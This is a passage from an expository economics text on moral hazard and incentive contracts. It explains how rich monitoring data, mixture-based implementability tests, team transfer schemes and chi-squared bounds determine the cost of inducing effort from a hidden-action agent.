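# Rich monitoring data and the limits of incentive contracts

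## The contracting problem and the cost of hidden action

Moral hazard is the incentive problem one person faces when she pays another to take an action that requires effort and cannot see which action he takes. For example, an employer sees a worker's output but not how carefully he works, and an insurer sees that a driver had an accident but not how he was driving. Economists call the party who designs the pay the principal and the party who chooses the action the agent, and by convention the principal is "she" and the agent "he". Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the problem much of its modern form, building on work by James Mirrlees.

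The principal has to base pay on signals, meaning anything that both parties can observe and a court can verify. If the signals revealed the action perfectly, she could pay for the action itself. Usually they reveal it only in part, and the same action then costs her more. The theory of contracts with rich monitoring data is about how large this extra cost is and how fast it falls as signals accumulate.

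*Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) gives the example of a factory worker who assembles a widget, which an automated quality-control system then scans n times for errors. The scans are noisy, so careful work sometimes gets a bad scan and careless work sometimes gets a good one. The worker acts once, and each scan is then an independent draw from a distribution that depends on his action. The number n measures how rich the data are.

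The principal offers a wage schedule that specifies the pay for each possible set of scans. If the worker accepts, he assembles the widget, the scans come in, and she pays him according to the schedule. She must also be able to commit to the schedule. Stole (1993) points out in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* that once the work is over but before the results are known, both sides would gain by swapping the risky pay for a fixed sum. A worker who expected that swap would have no reason to take care.

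### The problem in symbols

The agent chooses an action a from a finite list and incurs disutility c(a). The principal wants the target action a*, which does not have the lowest disutility on the list. Any other action is a deviation, and the deviations to worry about are mostly those with lower disutility than a*. A monitoring system gives the probability distribution of the signals x = (x1, ..., xn) for each action. The wage schedule is a function w(x).

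The agent's payoff is u(w) − c(a), where u is the utility of money. The function u rises with the wage but flattens out, so he is risk-averse: he prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. His outside option is worth 0. The principal is risk-neutral and cares only about average pay. Writing E[ · | a] for an average taken when the agent chooses a, her problem is to minimise E[w(x) | a*] subject to three conditions:

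- Incentive constraint: E[u(w(x)) | a*] − c(a*) ≥ E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a), for every deviation a.
- Participation constraint: E[u(w(x)) | a*] − c(a*) ≥ 0.
- Wage floor: w(x) is never below some fixed minimum.

The second-best cost is the lowest average pay that meets all three conditions. The floor on pay can be very low, but it matters because without one, a principal with poor data can sometimes do almost perfectly by threatening ruinous penalties after very rare signals.

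The principal must still decide which action to induce. Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, split this decision into two steps. The principal first finds the cheapest way to obtain each action, then compares the actions. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that the first step is a linear program for each action when the agent is risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative.

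Hidden action can change which action the principal targets in the second step. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines a machine's expected running time. If effort is visible, he gets a flat payment of 1/4 and exerts effort 1. If the contract can depend only on the return x from the machine's running time, the best schedule pays (1/4 + x/2)², and effort drops to 1/2. Welfare, counted as the principal's expected return plus half the agent's expected utility, falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Part of the loss from hidden action is therefore that the principal settles for less effort. With rich data, this part of the loss disappears. Frick and colleagues note that if one target is uniquely best when actions are visible, it is also the best target under hidden action once n is large enough. From here on, the target is fixed and the question is how much it costs to implement.

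### Working in utilities

The problem gets easier if the principal chooses utilities instead of wages. Let v(x) = u(w(x)) be the utility the agent gets from his pay after signals x, and let h be the inverse of u, so that h(v) is the wage that delivers utility v. She now minimises E[h(v(x)) | a*] subject to

- E[v(x) | a*] − c(a*) ≥ E[v(x) | a] − c(a), for every deviation a;
- E[v(x) | a*] − c(a*) ≥ 0;
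- v(x) at or above the utility of the lowest permitted wage.

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, explain why it helps to write the problem in terms of utilities v instead of wages. In the wage version, the curved function u appears on both sides of the incentive constraint, and it is not obvious that the usual optimality conditions identify the true minimum. They do in the utility version, because every constraint is linear in v and the cost h is convex (it curves upward, because u flattens out).

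The rewriting relies on the agent's payoff being his utility from money minus the cost of his action. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) assumes that his attitude to monetary risk does not depend on what he does. This excludes, for instance, a job in which working harder makes a person more cautious about money.

Suppose now that the principal could see the action. She could write what Holmstrom calls a forcing contract, which penalises anything other than a*, and the incentive constraint would drop out. Only participation would be left, so average utility from pay would have to be at least c(a*). Because h is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

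E[h(v) | a*] ≥ h(E[v | a*]) ≥ h(c(a*)).

Both inequalities become equalities when v equals c(a*) after every signal. The cheapest contract is therefore a flat wage of h(c(a*)), which is the first-best cost. The agency cost is the second-best cost minus the first-best cost.

Frick and colleagues use a convenient example in which the agent can exert effort 1, which lowers his utility by 0.8, or effort 0, which doesn't lower it. The principal wants effort 1. The agent's utility of money is u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.1w), which is 0 at a wage of 0 and never reaches 1. The wage that gives him utility v is h(v) = −10 ln(1 − v), for v below 1. The first-best cost is h(0.8) = −10 ln(0.2), or about 16.1.

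### Why hiding the action costs money

If this agent's effort is hidden and he is paid a flat 16.1, he will choose effort 0. The wage gives him utility of 0.8 at either effort level, so he is better off avoiding the 0.8 disutility of effort 1. Raising the flat wage does not change his choice. To get effort 1, the principal has to vary his pay, with more after signals that effort makes more likely.

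The simplest possible monitoring produces a single verdict, "good" or "bad". Suppose the verdict is good 90% of the time after effort 1 and 10% of the time after effort 0. Effort raises the chance of a good verdict by 0.8 and lowers the agent's utility by 0.8, so the agent will choose effort 1 only if the pay after a good verdict gives at least 1 more in utility than the pay after a bad one. If the participation constraint holds exactly, these utilities are 0.9 and −0.1. The agent then receives a wage of about 23.0 after a good verdict and pays the principal about 1.0 after a bad one. The average wage is 20.6, 4.5 above the first-best cost.

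The extra 4.5 does not make the agent better off. His average utility from pay is still 0.8, equal to his disutility from effort. The extra money compensates him for risk that he faces only because the principal cannot see what he did.

The same reasoning holds for any signals. The principal can lower v by the same amount after every signal without changing the agent's comparison between actions, and it saves her money, so she does it until participation holds with equality or she runs into the floor. If the floor does not get in the way, E[v | a*] = c(a*) and the agency cost is

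E[h(v) | a*] − h(E[v | a*]),

the gap in Jensen's inequality. Incentives set how much v has to vary, and the curvature of h sets the price of that variation.

Laffont and Martimort work out a case where the gap has a neat formula. Let h(v) = v + rv²/2, where r measures risk aversion, let effort cost ψ, and let it raise the chance of a good outcome from p0 to p1. The agency cost is then

rψ² p1(1 − p1) / (2(p1 − p0)²).

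This is half the curvature of h times the variance of v. It grows with risk aversion and the cost of effort. It also grows very fast as p1 and p0 get closer, because when the verdict barely responds to effort, motivating effort takes a very large difference in pay between verdicts.

The formula is exact only for that particular h. For the agent above, with the curvature of h measured at v = 0.8, it gives an agency cost of 11.25. This overstates the true cost of 4.5 because his h is much less curved at the low utility he gets after a bad verdict. Variance is a good guide to how the agency cost shrinks as data improve, but it can be a poor guide to the size of that cost.

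If the verdict is right 99% of the time after either action, the spread in utility falls from 1 to about 0.82, and an agent who exerts effort almost never suffers the bad outcome. The average wage drops to about 16.35 and the agency cost to about 0.25, so reducing the error rate by a factor of ten reduces the agency cost by a factor of eighteen.

### Risk-neutral agents and the wage floor

Hidden action adds no cost when the agent is risk-neutral. If u is linear, so is h, and the gap in Jensen's inequality is zero however much pay varies. Suppose effort costs the agent 0.8 in money and the verdict is still 90/10. The principal pays him 0.9 after a good verdict and collects 0.1 from him after a bad one. This makes effort just worthwhile for the agent, and the principal's average payment is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8, the first-best cost.

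Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, prove a broader version. If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can replace any contract, even one that depends on the action itself, with one that lets the agent keep the whole payoff from his work in return for a fixed payment. This payment equals what the principal received on average under the original contract. Neither side loses, so there is nothing to gain from monitoring the agent. Stole describes this as selling the enterprise to him.

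This works only if the agent can lose money. With a wage floor of zero, the principal in the 90/10 case cannot collect the 0.1. The best she can do is pay 1 after a good verdict and nothing after a bad one, for an average of 0.9. Unlike the risk premium, the extra 0.1 makes the agent better off, so economists call it a rent.

Dütting and colleagues give a slightly larger example, in which three actions cost the agent 0, 1 and 2 and lead to the best outcome with probability 0, 1/2 and 5/6. Under the principal's best contract, she pays 3 after the best outcome and nothing otherwise, and the agent chooses the costliest action. She pays 2.5 on average for an action that costs 2. If negative payments were possible, she could lower every payment by 0.5 without changing the incentives, and would then pay exactly 2 on average.

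For most of what follows, the agent is risk-averse and the floor is low enough that he earns no rent, so the agency cost is just the premium he is paid for bearing risk.

### How much the signals reveal

With many scans, the principal needs a way to boil them down. For a given deviation a, take each signal, divide its probability under the target action by its probability under a, and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms over the n signals is the log-likelihood score:

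L = (1/n) × the sum over i of ln[ p(xi | a*) / p(xi | a) ].

A positive score means that the signals as a whole are more likely under the target action than under the deviation, and a negative score means the reverse. Frick and colleagues note that when there are only two actions, the principal loses nothing by basing pay on the score alone and never lowering pay as the score rises. Their paper focuses on pass-fail contracts, which pay one wage above a cutoff score and another below it.

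Suppose a scan comes out clean 99% of the time after careful work and 20% of the time after careless work. A clean scan contributes ln(0.99/0.20), about 1.60, and a bad scan contributes ln(0.01/0.80), about −4.38, so it takes nearly three clean scans to offset one bad one. The average score is about 0.40 if eight of ten scans are clean and about −0.20 if seven are.

The principal designed the contract so that the agent would choose the target action, and in the model she knows that he did, whatever the scans show. She pays less after a low score because she promised to, and that promise made him take care. As Holmstrom warns, the score is therefore not quite her verdict on what he did.

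The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how much evidence one signal carries on average. For two distributions p and q,

KL(p, q) = the average of ln[ p(x) / q(x) ] when x comes from p.

KL(p, q) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The order of p and q matters. With the scans just described, KL(careless, careful) is 0.8 × 4.38 − 0.2 × 1.60, or about 3.2, while KL(careful, careless) is 0.99 × 1.60 − 0.01 × 4.38, or about 1.5. Scans reveal careless work faster than they confirm careful work, because a bad scan is so rare after careful work. Apart from the sign, the two numbers are also the average scores, which are about 1.5 if the worker is careful and −3.2 if he is careless. Other measures of the distance between distributions include the chi-squared divergence, which is useful for calculating the least a contract can cost.

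The agent with effort cost 0.8 still needs a monitoring system that produces more than one verdict. Frick and colleagues give him normally distributed signals with variance 1 and a mean of 1 if he works and 0 if he does not. They set the wage floor at or below −10 ln 2, about −6.9. A signal x contributes x − 1/2 to the score, so the score is the average signal minus one half. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 1/2 in both directions.

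One such signal is weak evidence of whether the agent worked, because an agent who works gets a negative score about 31% of the time. With 16 signals, that falls to about 2%.

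## Checking whether the data can tell actions apart

Before the principal works out what to pay, she needs to know whether any wage schedule can induce the target action. At a minimum, the signal distribution under the target must differ from the distribution under each action that costs the agent less. If a less costly action produced the same distribution, the agent's average pay would be the same for both actions under any schedule, so he would choose the less costly one.

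If the agent has only two actions and nothing limits the size of payments, this is also enough. Some signal is more likely under the target than under the deviation, and the principal can raise the reward for that signal until the agent no longer gains by deviating. With three or more actions, the principal has to check more than this.

### Mixtures of other actions

Suppose the factory worker can choose low, middle or high effort, and each check of his widget gives a pass or a fail. The table gives the probabilities for one check and for two independent checks of the same widget.

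| Effort | Cost | Pass in one check | No pass in two | One pass in two | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| High | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Even mix of low and high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The principal wants middle effort and has one pass/fail check. Incentives depend only on the gap g between the worker's utility from a pass and his utility from a fail. He prefers middle to low effort only if 0.3g is at least 0.6, so g has to be 2 or more. He prefers middle to high effort only if 0.3g is at most 0.4, so g can't exceed 4/3. Any bonus big enough to make him prefer middle effort to low will therefore make him choose high effort.

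The mix in the last row passes one check exactly as often as middle effort and costs the worker 0.1 less. Comparing the actions two at a time would not have revealed this problem, because the three pass probabilities are all different. Under any pay schedule, the mix brings the same average pay as middle effort, so its lower cost leaves the worker better off on average. The worker can exploit this without randomizing, because at least one action in the mix must also leave the worker better off than middle effort.

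Mixes like this are the only obstacle to implementing a*. The principal can implement a* if and only if no mixture of the other actions reproduces its signal distribution at a lower expected cost. *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models* (Sekiguchi, 2001) states this result, which comes from *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991). The result assumes that there are finitely many actions and signals and that the agent's utility of money has no upper or lower limit.

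The proof uses linear duality. Number the deviations i = 1, ..., m. Let ci be the cost of deviation i and pi(x) the probability of signals x under it, and let c* and p*(x) be the same things for the target. The principal needs utilities v(x) such that, for every i,

the sum over x of v(x)[p*(x) − pi(x)] ≥ c* − ci.

Suppose first that a cheaper mixture exists, with weights λi that add up to 1. If we multiply each constraint by its λi and add the results, the left side is zero, because the mixture has the same signal distribution as the target. The right side is c* minus the cost of the mixture, which is positive. Zero would have to be at least as large as a positive number, so no v satisfies every constraint.

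Now suppose that no v works. Let K be the set of all lists (z1, ..., zm) for which some v makes the left side of each constraint at least zi. K is a closed convex cone, and the list of cost differences c* − ci lies outside it. A separating hyperplane therefore gives weights λi for which the weighted sum is at most zero for every list in K and positive for the list of cost differences. No weight can be negative, because K contains lists with arbitrarily negative entries. Since both v and −v are allowed, the weighted sum of the left sides must be zero for every v, so the sum of λi[p*(x) − pi(x)] is zero for every x. Dividing the weights by their total gives a mixture that reproduces p* and costs less than c*. The principal can still meet the participation constraint by raising v by the same amount after every signal.

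Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, reaches the same conclusion through a game in which the principal picks a payment scheme and an opponent picks a deviation for the agent. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter. So if for every deviation there is a scheme that discourages it, then a single scheme discourages them all. The deviations must include mixtures. In the widget example, one bonus discourages low effort and another discourages high effort, but no bonus discourages an even mix of the two.

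An action passes the test if no mixture of the other actions reproduces p*, whatever the mixture costs. Hermalin and Katz call this the convex-hull condition. Sekiguchi points out that it holds for any action that makes some signal more likely, or less likely, than every other action does. High effort makes a pass most likely and low effort makes it least likely, so only middle effort was in doubt. Whether middle effort passes the test depends on costs. If middle effort cost 0.4 instead of 0.6, any g between 4/3 and 2 would implement it with a single check.

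The failure can affect the action the principal would choose if she could see effort. Suppose a pass is worth 1.5 to her and the worker's utility of money is √w, so giving him utility v costs her v². With visible effort, she would earn 0.30 from low effort, 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.39 from middle effort and 0.20 from high effort. She would therefore choose middle effort, but she can't induce it with only one check.

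Sekiguchi proves that this never happens to an action that would still be best if the principal could order the agent to randomise. In his model, the principal's revenue depends only on the signals, so she would prefer a cheaper mixture with the same signals, which would bring in the same revenue for a lower wage. In the example, she would order the even mix and earn 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. This test requires her to know the expected revenue and cost of each action, but not the full signal distributions, which helps when the signals are too complicated to list.

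Implementability matters even more when the principal sees the action but can't prove it in court. In Hermalin and Katz's model, she can make a new offer after the agent has acted, replacing his risky pay with a sure wage that is worth exactly as much to him, given what he did. His payoff from each action is the same as under the original schedule, so he still chooses the target action, but he no longer bears any risk. The principal then gets every implementable action at the first-best cost, though she still can't implement an action that fails the mixture test.

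### Limits on pay

The proof lets v take any value, but real pay has limits. Take the earlier agent with effort cost 0.8, whose utility of money stays below 1, and suppose a single verdict is right with probability q at either effort level. To induce effort, the utilities after a good and a bad verdict must differ by at least 0.8/(2q − 1). For the agent to accept the contract, pay must give an average utility of at least 0.8. Because utility stays below 1, (1 − q) times the difference must then be below 0.2. Both conditions can hold only if q is above 5/6. If the verdict is right 80% of the time, effort passes the mixture test, but no wages would induce this agent to accept the contract and exert effort.

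Rahman gives a version of the test for bounded payments. His agents are risk-neutral, but for a single agent the same formula works in utilities. Leaving participation aside, if v has to stay between −z and z, the principal can implement the target exactly when every mixture satisfies

c* − (cost of the mixture) ≤ z × the sum over x of |p*(x) − (probability of x under the mixture)|.

A lower-effort mixture of actions that almost matches the target is therefore nearly as bad as one that matches it exactly, because deterring it requires huge payments. This also makes small errors in estimated probabilities dangerous.

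### A second look at the same action

Checking the same widget twice distinguishes middle effort from the even mix. The probability of exactly one pass is 0.50 under middle effort and 0.32 under the mix.

A simple contract can make middle effort the worker's best choice. The principal rewards him if the widget passes at least one of the two checks, which happens with probability 0.36, 0.75 and 0.96 at the three effort levels. Going from low to middle effort adds 0.39 to his chance of the reward, and going from middle to high adds only 0.21. A reward worth 1.6 in utility gives him a payoff of 0.576 from low effort, 0.600 from middle and 0.536 from high. Any reward between about 1.54 and 1.90 works, and Rahman's formula also gives 1.54 as the smallest gap between the highest and lowest utility that can work here. Pay proportional to the number of passes still fails, because the average number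 of passes is the same under the mix as under middle effort.

Two independent draws expose every mixture in this way, however many actions and signal values there are. Let p*(y) and pi(y) now stand for the probability that one draw takes the value y. If a mixture with weights λi reproduced the distribution of two draws, it would have to match the first draw alone,

p*(y) = the sum of λi pi(y),

and it would also have to match the chance that both draws equal y,

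p*(y)² = the sum of λi pi(y)².

Subtract the square of the first equation from the second. The result is that the variance of pi(y) across the actions in the mixture is zero. Every action in the mixture therefore gives y the same probability as the target does. This holds for every y, so the mixture can contain only actions that have the target's distribution already. If each deviation has a different distribution from the target on a single draw, no such mixture exists. (For continuous signals, replace y with any range of values.)

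For example, with one pass-fail check, each action is a point on a line at its pass probability p, and any point between two others is a weighted average of them. With two checks, each action also has a probability p² of passing both, so it is a point on the curve (p, p²). No point on that curve is a weighted average of other points on it.

With rich data and no limits on pay, the principal can go back to comparing the target with one deviation at a time. This depends on the agent choosing once, so that all the draws concern the same action. If the two checks were of different widgets, the worker could toss a coin separately for each one, and the probabilities of zero, one and two passes would be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, the same as under middle effort. The draws must also be independent once the action is fixed. If a badly lit camera produces both verdicts, the second may repeat the first.

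### Full rank and the column space

Work on long-run relationships often uses a stronger condition. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) studies which outcomes patient players can sustain when they see only noisy public signals of each other's behaviour. One of its conditions is individual full rank, which requires the signal distributions of an agent's actions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025), for example, still uses this assumption.

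Under full rank, the principal can choose any list of average utilities, one for each action, and find a schedule that delivers it. She can therefore implement any action whatever the costs are, provided pay has no limits. She can also do things the mixture test does not guarantee, such as making the agent indifferent between all his actions. With two widget checks, utilities of about −0.51, 0.88 and 1.16 for zero, one and two passes give the worker average utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 at the three effort levels, exactly offsetting the cost of each.

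One pass-fail check can't give full rank with three actions, because it has only two results. More draws fix this too, but the number needed now depends on the number of actions. If an agent has k actions with different one-draw distributions, k − 1 independent draws are always enough. To see why, pick an action i. For each other action j, some function of one draw averages zero under j but not under i. Apply each of these k − 1 functions to a different draw and multiply the results. Because the draws are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, which is zero under every action except i. A schedule of utilities proportional to this product therefore has a nonzero average only under action i. Adding up k such schedules, one for each action and each scaled as needed, produces any list of average utilities.

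For pass-fail checks, k − 1 is also the minimum number needed for full rank. The order of the results carries no information about the action, so n checks give only n + 1 useful outcomes. With four effort levels and two checks, full rank fails, although the principal can still implement each of the four levels.

The same algebra can compare two monitoring systems. In *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, the agent's action affects a true outcome, and the principal sees a noisy measure of that outcome. A matrix E represents the measure, with a row for each outcome and a column for each signal. If v is the list of utilities the contract attaches to the signals, then Ev lists the agent's average utility after each true outcome. The contract affects his choice of action only through these averages. The column space of E is the set of all such lists that contracts can produce.

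Measure E can implement every action that measure E′ can, for every set of actions, cost function and unbounded utility of money, if and only if the column space of E contains that of E′. Equivalently, E′ = EG for some matrix G, which may have negative entries. If this condition holds and a contract v′ works under E′, then v = Gv′ works under E, since EGv′ = E′v′. If it fails, E′ can produce some list of average utilities that E can't. The proof then constructs an agent whose marginal costs at the target equal that list, so the principal can obtain the target under E′ but not under E.

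In the widget worker's case, the three effort levels serve as the true outcomes. Suppose a coin toss replaces the single check's result half the time, so the pass probabilities become 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65. The noisier check has the same column space as the original, so the principal can implement the same actions with it. Where she used to give a utility of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, she now gives 1.5 and −0.5, and the average utilities at the three effort levels are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Two checks do better than one because their column space contains every possible list of three numbers. A third check can't add to that, though it can make the incentives cheaper.

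So noise alone does not stop the principal from implementing an action, as long as she can vary pay enough. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, finds the same for an agent whose job is to learn something. For example, a firm might hire a consultant to predict a product's long-run profits but have to base the consultant's pay on early sales, before those profits are known. If the rows of the firm's matrix are linearly independent, the firm can motivate any feasible research, however noisy the early sales are, but the cost can be arbitrarily high. The column space does not measure that cost. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* compares costs using two stricter rankings, the conic-span and zonotope orders.

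### Several agents who share a signal

If several agents share one signal and the principal can pay out any total, she can apply the mixture test to each agent in turn, holding the others at their target actions, because each agent's incentive constraint involves only his own pay. The problem is harder for partners who split what they earn, since their pay has to add up to a fixed total after every signal.

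Holmstrom analysed such teams in 1982. In his model, the partners' efforts determine output x without noise, and partner i receives a share si(x). Each partner works until the slope of his share times his marginal product equals his marginal cost. Efficient effort requires marginal product to equal marginal cost, so every share would need a slope of 1. But the shares add up to x, so their slopes add up to 1 and can't all equal 1. Holmstrom's solution was to bring in an outsider who can absorb the difference between output and the partners' total pay. As Rahman describes it, everyone gets paid if output is good and nobody does if it is bad.

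The difficulty is similar when the signal is noisy. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* (2024), two players each choose effort or shirking. Both get 2 if both exert effort, and a player who shirks alone gets 3. They see only a good or bad signal, and its probabilities are the same whichever player shirks. Suppose the signal is good with probability 0.9 if both exert effort and 0.5 if one shirks. If the players can pay an outsider, making each lose 2.5 after a bad signal is enough to deter shirking, because shirking raises the chance of that loss by 0.4, which offsets the gain of 1. Without an outsider, one player has to receive whatever the other loses, so their transfers always sum to zero. Deterring both players would require each one's transfer to be at least 2.5 higher after a good signal than after a bad one, which is impossible because the sum would then have to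 be at least 5 higher.

The players can solve this if the signal also identifies the likely shirker. Two signals, "suspect 1" and "suspect 2", replace the bad signal, and each has probability 0.1 if both players exert effort. If one player shirks, the probability of the signal that points to him rises to 0.5 and the other stays at 0.1. The suspect pays the other player 2.5. Shirking therefore raises a player's expected payment by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which is just enough to deter it, and no money leaves the partnership.

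Legros and Matsushima found the exact condition for such balanced transfers in 1991, and Sekiguchi notes that they used the same theorem on linear inequalities as Hermalin and Katz. The duality argument now has an extra constraint, that transfers add up to zero after each signal. Transfers that support the target exist unless there is a set of plans, one for each partner, such that the signal distribution is the same whichever single partner switches to his plan, and the partners' gains from switching add up to more than zero. A plan can be a mixture of actions and can include the target action. In the example with one bad signal, "shirk" is such a plan for both players, because each gains 1 by shirking and the signal distribution is the same whichever of them does it.

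Pairwise full rank is a simpler condition that rules this out whatever the gains are. For two agents, it requires the target's signal distribution and all the distributions that result when either agent alone changes his action to be linearly independent. Each agent then has individual full rank, and no deviation by one can be mistaken for a deviation by the other. Two agents with two actions each need at least three signal values for this, so a good-or-bad signal is never enough. *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), a summary of the 1994 article, notes that almost every game has some profile of actions with this property once there are enough possible signals.

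Partners often need less information. *Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) shows that identifying someone as innocent is enough. Suppose the signal looks the same whether partner 1 or partner 2 shirked, but would look different if partner 3 had. When the signal suggests that one of the first two shirked, both can pay partner 3. Partner 3 can't exploit this as long as he can't make that signal more likely.

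### Who monitors the monitor

Often a person has to collect the signals, and that person may also shirk. Rahman's working paper (published version 2012) models an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday 1 and looking costs Robinson 1. Robinson learns whether Friday worked if he looks and learns nothing otherwise. Only Robinson knows what he saw.

Robinson has no reason to lie under a flat wage, but he also has no reason to look. If the owner rewards him for reporting that Friday worked, he will report it without looking. Rahman's solution is for the owner to ask a question whose answer she already knows. With probability 0.9 she secretly tells Friday to work, and otherwise she secretly tells him to shirk. Independently, she asks Robinson to look with probability 0.1. When she has asked him to look, she pays him 1/0.9, or about 1.11, if he reports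 work and Friday's instructions were to work. She pays him 10 if he reports shirking and Friday's instructions were to shirk. Otherwise he gets nothing.

If Robinson looks, he always collects, and his expected pay is 2, which leaves him 1 after the cost of looking. If he doesn't look, either report earns him 1 on average. He is therefore indifferent between looking and not looking, and slightly higher payments would make him strictly prefer to look. Friday gets 10 if his instructions were to work, the owner asked Robinson to look, and Robinson reports work. When Friday works, this payment averages 1, which covers his effort.

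The secret instruction exposes Robinson in the same way as a second check exposes a mixture. In another of Rahman's examples, Bob chooses L, M or R, and Ann chooses U or D. The signal is always "1" after L and always "2" after M. After R, it is "1" with probability 1/2 if Ann chose U and 1/3 if she chose D. Whichever action Ann takes, some mix of L and M gives the same signal probabilities as R, so individual full rank fails. But the mix Bob needs depends on Ann's action, which he doesn't know. Suppose he gains 1 by playing L or M instead of R, and the principal secretly tells Ann to play U or D with equal probability. The principal can pay Bob 12 for signal "1" if she told Ann to play U, and 12 for signal "2" if she told Ann to play D. Bob then gets 7 in total from each of his three actions, so he is willing to play R, which he would never be if his pay could depend only on the signal.

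Robinson may have deviations that no one can detect, but Rahman argues that they do no harm, so the owner doesn't need an endless chain of monitors. An undetectable deviation produces the same reports as looking does, whatever Friday does, so it still reveals whether Friday worked. The owner can let Robinson do that instead. With finitely many actions, repeating this eventually leads her to one that monitors Friday and that Robinson has no profitable, undetectable way to avoid. Only deviations from the behaviour she ultimately wants have to be detectable, and occasional monitoring is enough to detect them.

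Rahman finds similar arrangements in use. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, occasionally gives workers who judge image quality a picture whose quality is already known.

The scheme needs large payments if the owner wants Friday to work almost always and Robinson to look almost never. If she cuts both the shirking and the looking from 10% to 1%, the payments of 10 rise to 100. Collusion is the more serious weakness, because if Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were, Robinson can give the right answer without looking, and neither has to make any effort.

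## Calculating the least a contract must cost

Once the principal knows that some wage schedule implements the target action, she can calculate a lower limit on the agency cost before designing the schedule. The limit depends on how much the agent would save by deviating, how much deviating would change the signals, and how much it costs to make his pay risky.

### How much the agent's utility has to vary

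Take one deviation a that costs the agent less than the target, and let Δ = c(a*) − c(a) be his saving. For each set of signals x, let R(x) = p(x | a) / p(x | a*) be the ratio of the deviation's probability to the target's. Averaging v(x)R(x) under the target gives the same number as averaging v(x) under the deviation, so the incentive constraint becomes

E[v(x)(1 − R(x)) | a*] ≥ Δ.

Under the target, R averages 1, so 1 − R averages zero. The left side is therefore the covariance between the agent's utility from pay and 1 − R. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of 1 − R is the chi-squared divergence,

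χ² = E[(R(x) − 1)² | a*] = the sum over x of [p(x | a) − p(x | a*)]² / p(x | a*).

Squaring both sides then gives

Var(v) ≥ Δ² / χ².

The step is common outside economics. *DARC* (2026), a paper on selecting language model outputs, uses it to bound how far an average reward can fall when the underlying distribution shifts by a given chi-squared divergence.

In the earlier example with one verdict that is right 90% of the time, χ² is 0.8²/(0.9 × 0.1), or about 7.1, and Δ is 0.8, so the variance must be at least 0.09. The contract with utilities of 0.9 and −0.1 has exactly this variance. Laffont and Martimort's formula for the agency cost is this bound multiplied by half the curvature of their h.

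A signal that is rare under the target can account for nearly all of χ². In the earlier scanning example, a bad scan has probability 0.01 after careful work and 0.8 after careless work. χ² is about 63, and the bad scan contributes 62.4 of that.

If the agent has several possible deviations, each one gives a bound, and so does each mixture of them. For the widget worker whose middle effort costs 0.6, with one pass/fail check, the deviation to low effort gives a bound of 0.36/0.36 = 1. But an even mix of low and high effort costs the worker less than middle effort and has a χ² of zero, so its bound is infinite.

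With two checks, low effort alone gives a lower bound of 0.4237 on the variance, and a mix with 5% high effort raises it to 0.4244. No mixture gives a higher bound, and a contract can achieve this variance. That contract gives the worker 1.11 less utility than average after no passes, 0.28 more after one pass and 0.56 more after two. The same duality argument as in the mixture test shows that the highest bound from any mixture always equals the smallest possible variance, as long as nothing limits pay.

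### Turning variance into money

Suppose the second derivative of h is at least m at every utility the principal is allowed to give. Then h(v) − mv²/2 is still convex, and Jensen's inequality applied to it gives

E[h(v)] ≥ h(E[v]) + (m/2) Var(v).

The agent participates only if E[v] is at least c(a*), so the first term on the right is at least the first-best cost. The agency cost is therefore at least mΔ² / (2χ²).

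For the agent with h(v) = −10 ln(1 − v), the second derivative is 10/(1 − v)². A wage floor of −10 ln 2 keeps utility at or above −1, where the second derivative is 2.5. With the 90% verdict, the lower bound on the agency cost is 1.25 × 0.09, or about 0.11, while the true cost is 4.5. The bound is so low because it uses the second derivative at the floor for every utility, and at the agent's average utility of 0.8 the second derivative is 250.

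The principal can do better by comparing h with its tangent line at c(a*). Let K be the smallest value, over all permitted utilities v, of

[h(v) − h(c(a*)) − h′(c(a*))(v − c(a*))] / (v − c(a*))².

The agency cost is then at least KΔ²/χ². For this agent, K is about 20.7, and the bound with the 90% verdict rises to about 1.9.

The curvature of h equals the agent's absolute risk aversion divided by the square of his marginal utility of money, so it usually changes with his wealth W. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, work this out for an agent with constant relative risk aversion γ. His marginal utility is W^(−γ), so the money needed to compensate him for a fixed disutility of effort is proportional to W^γ. If the variance of his utility stays bounded, the agency cost scales as W^(2γ−1), and its ratio to the cost of compensating effort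 scales as W^(γ−1). This ratio approaches zero as his wealth grows if γ is below 1, but not with log utility, where γ is 1. Swinkels and Chade (2020), in *The Moral Hazard Problem with High Stakes*, show that the cost of implementing effort takes a simple form when the agent's outside option is large, under assumptions that exclude log utility.

### Normally distributed signals

Now give the same agent n normal signals with variance 1 and a mean of 1 if he works and 0 if he doesn't. For one signal, R = exp(1/2 − x), and the average of R² when he works is e. The signals are independent, so the average for all n is exp(n), and

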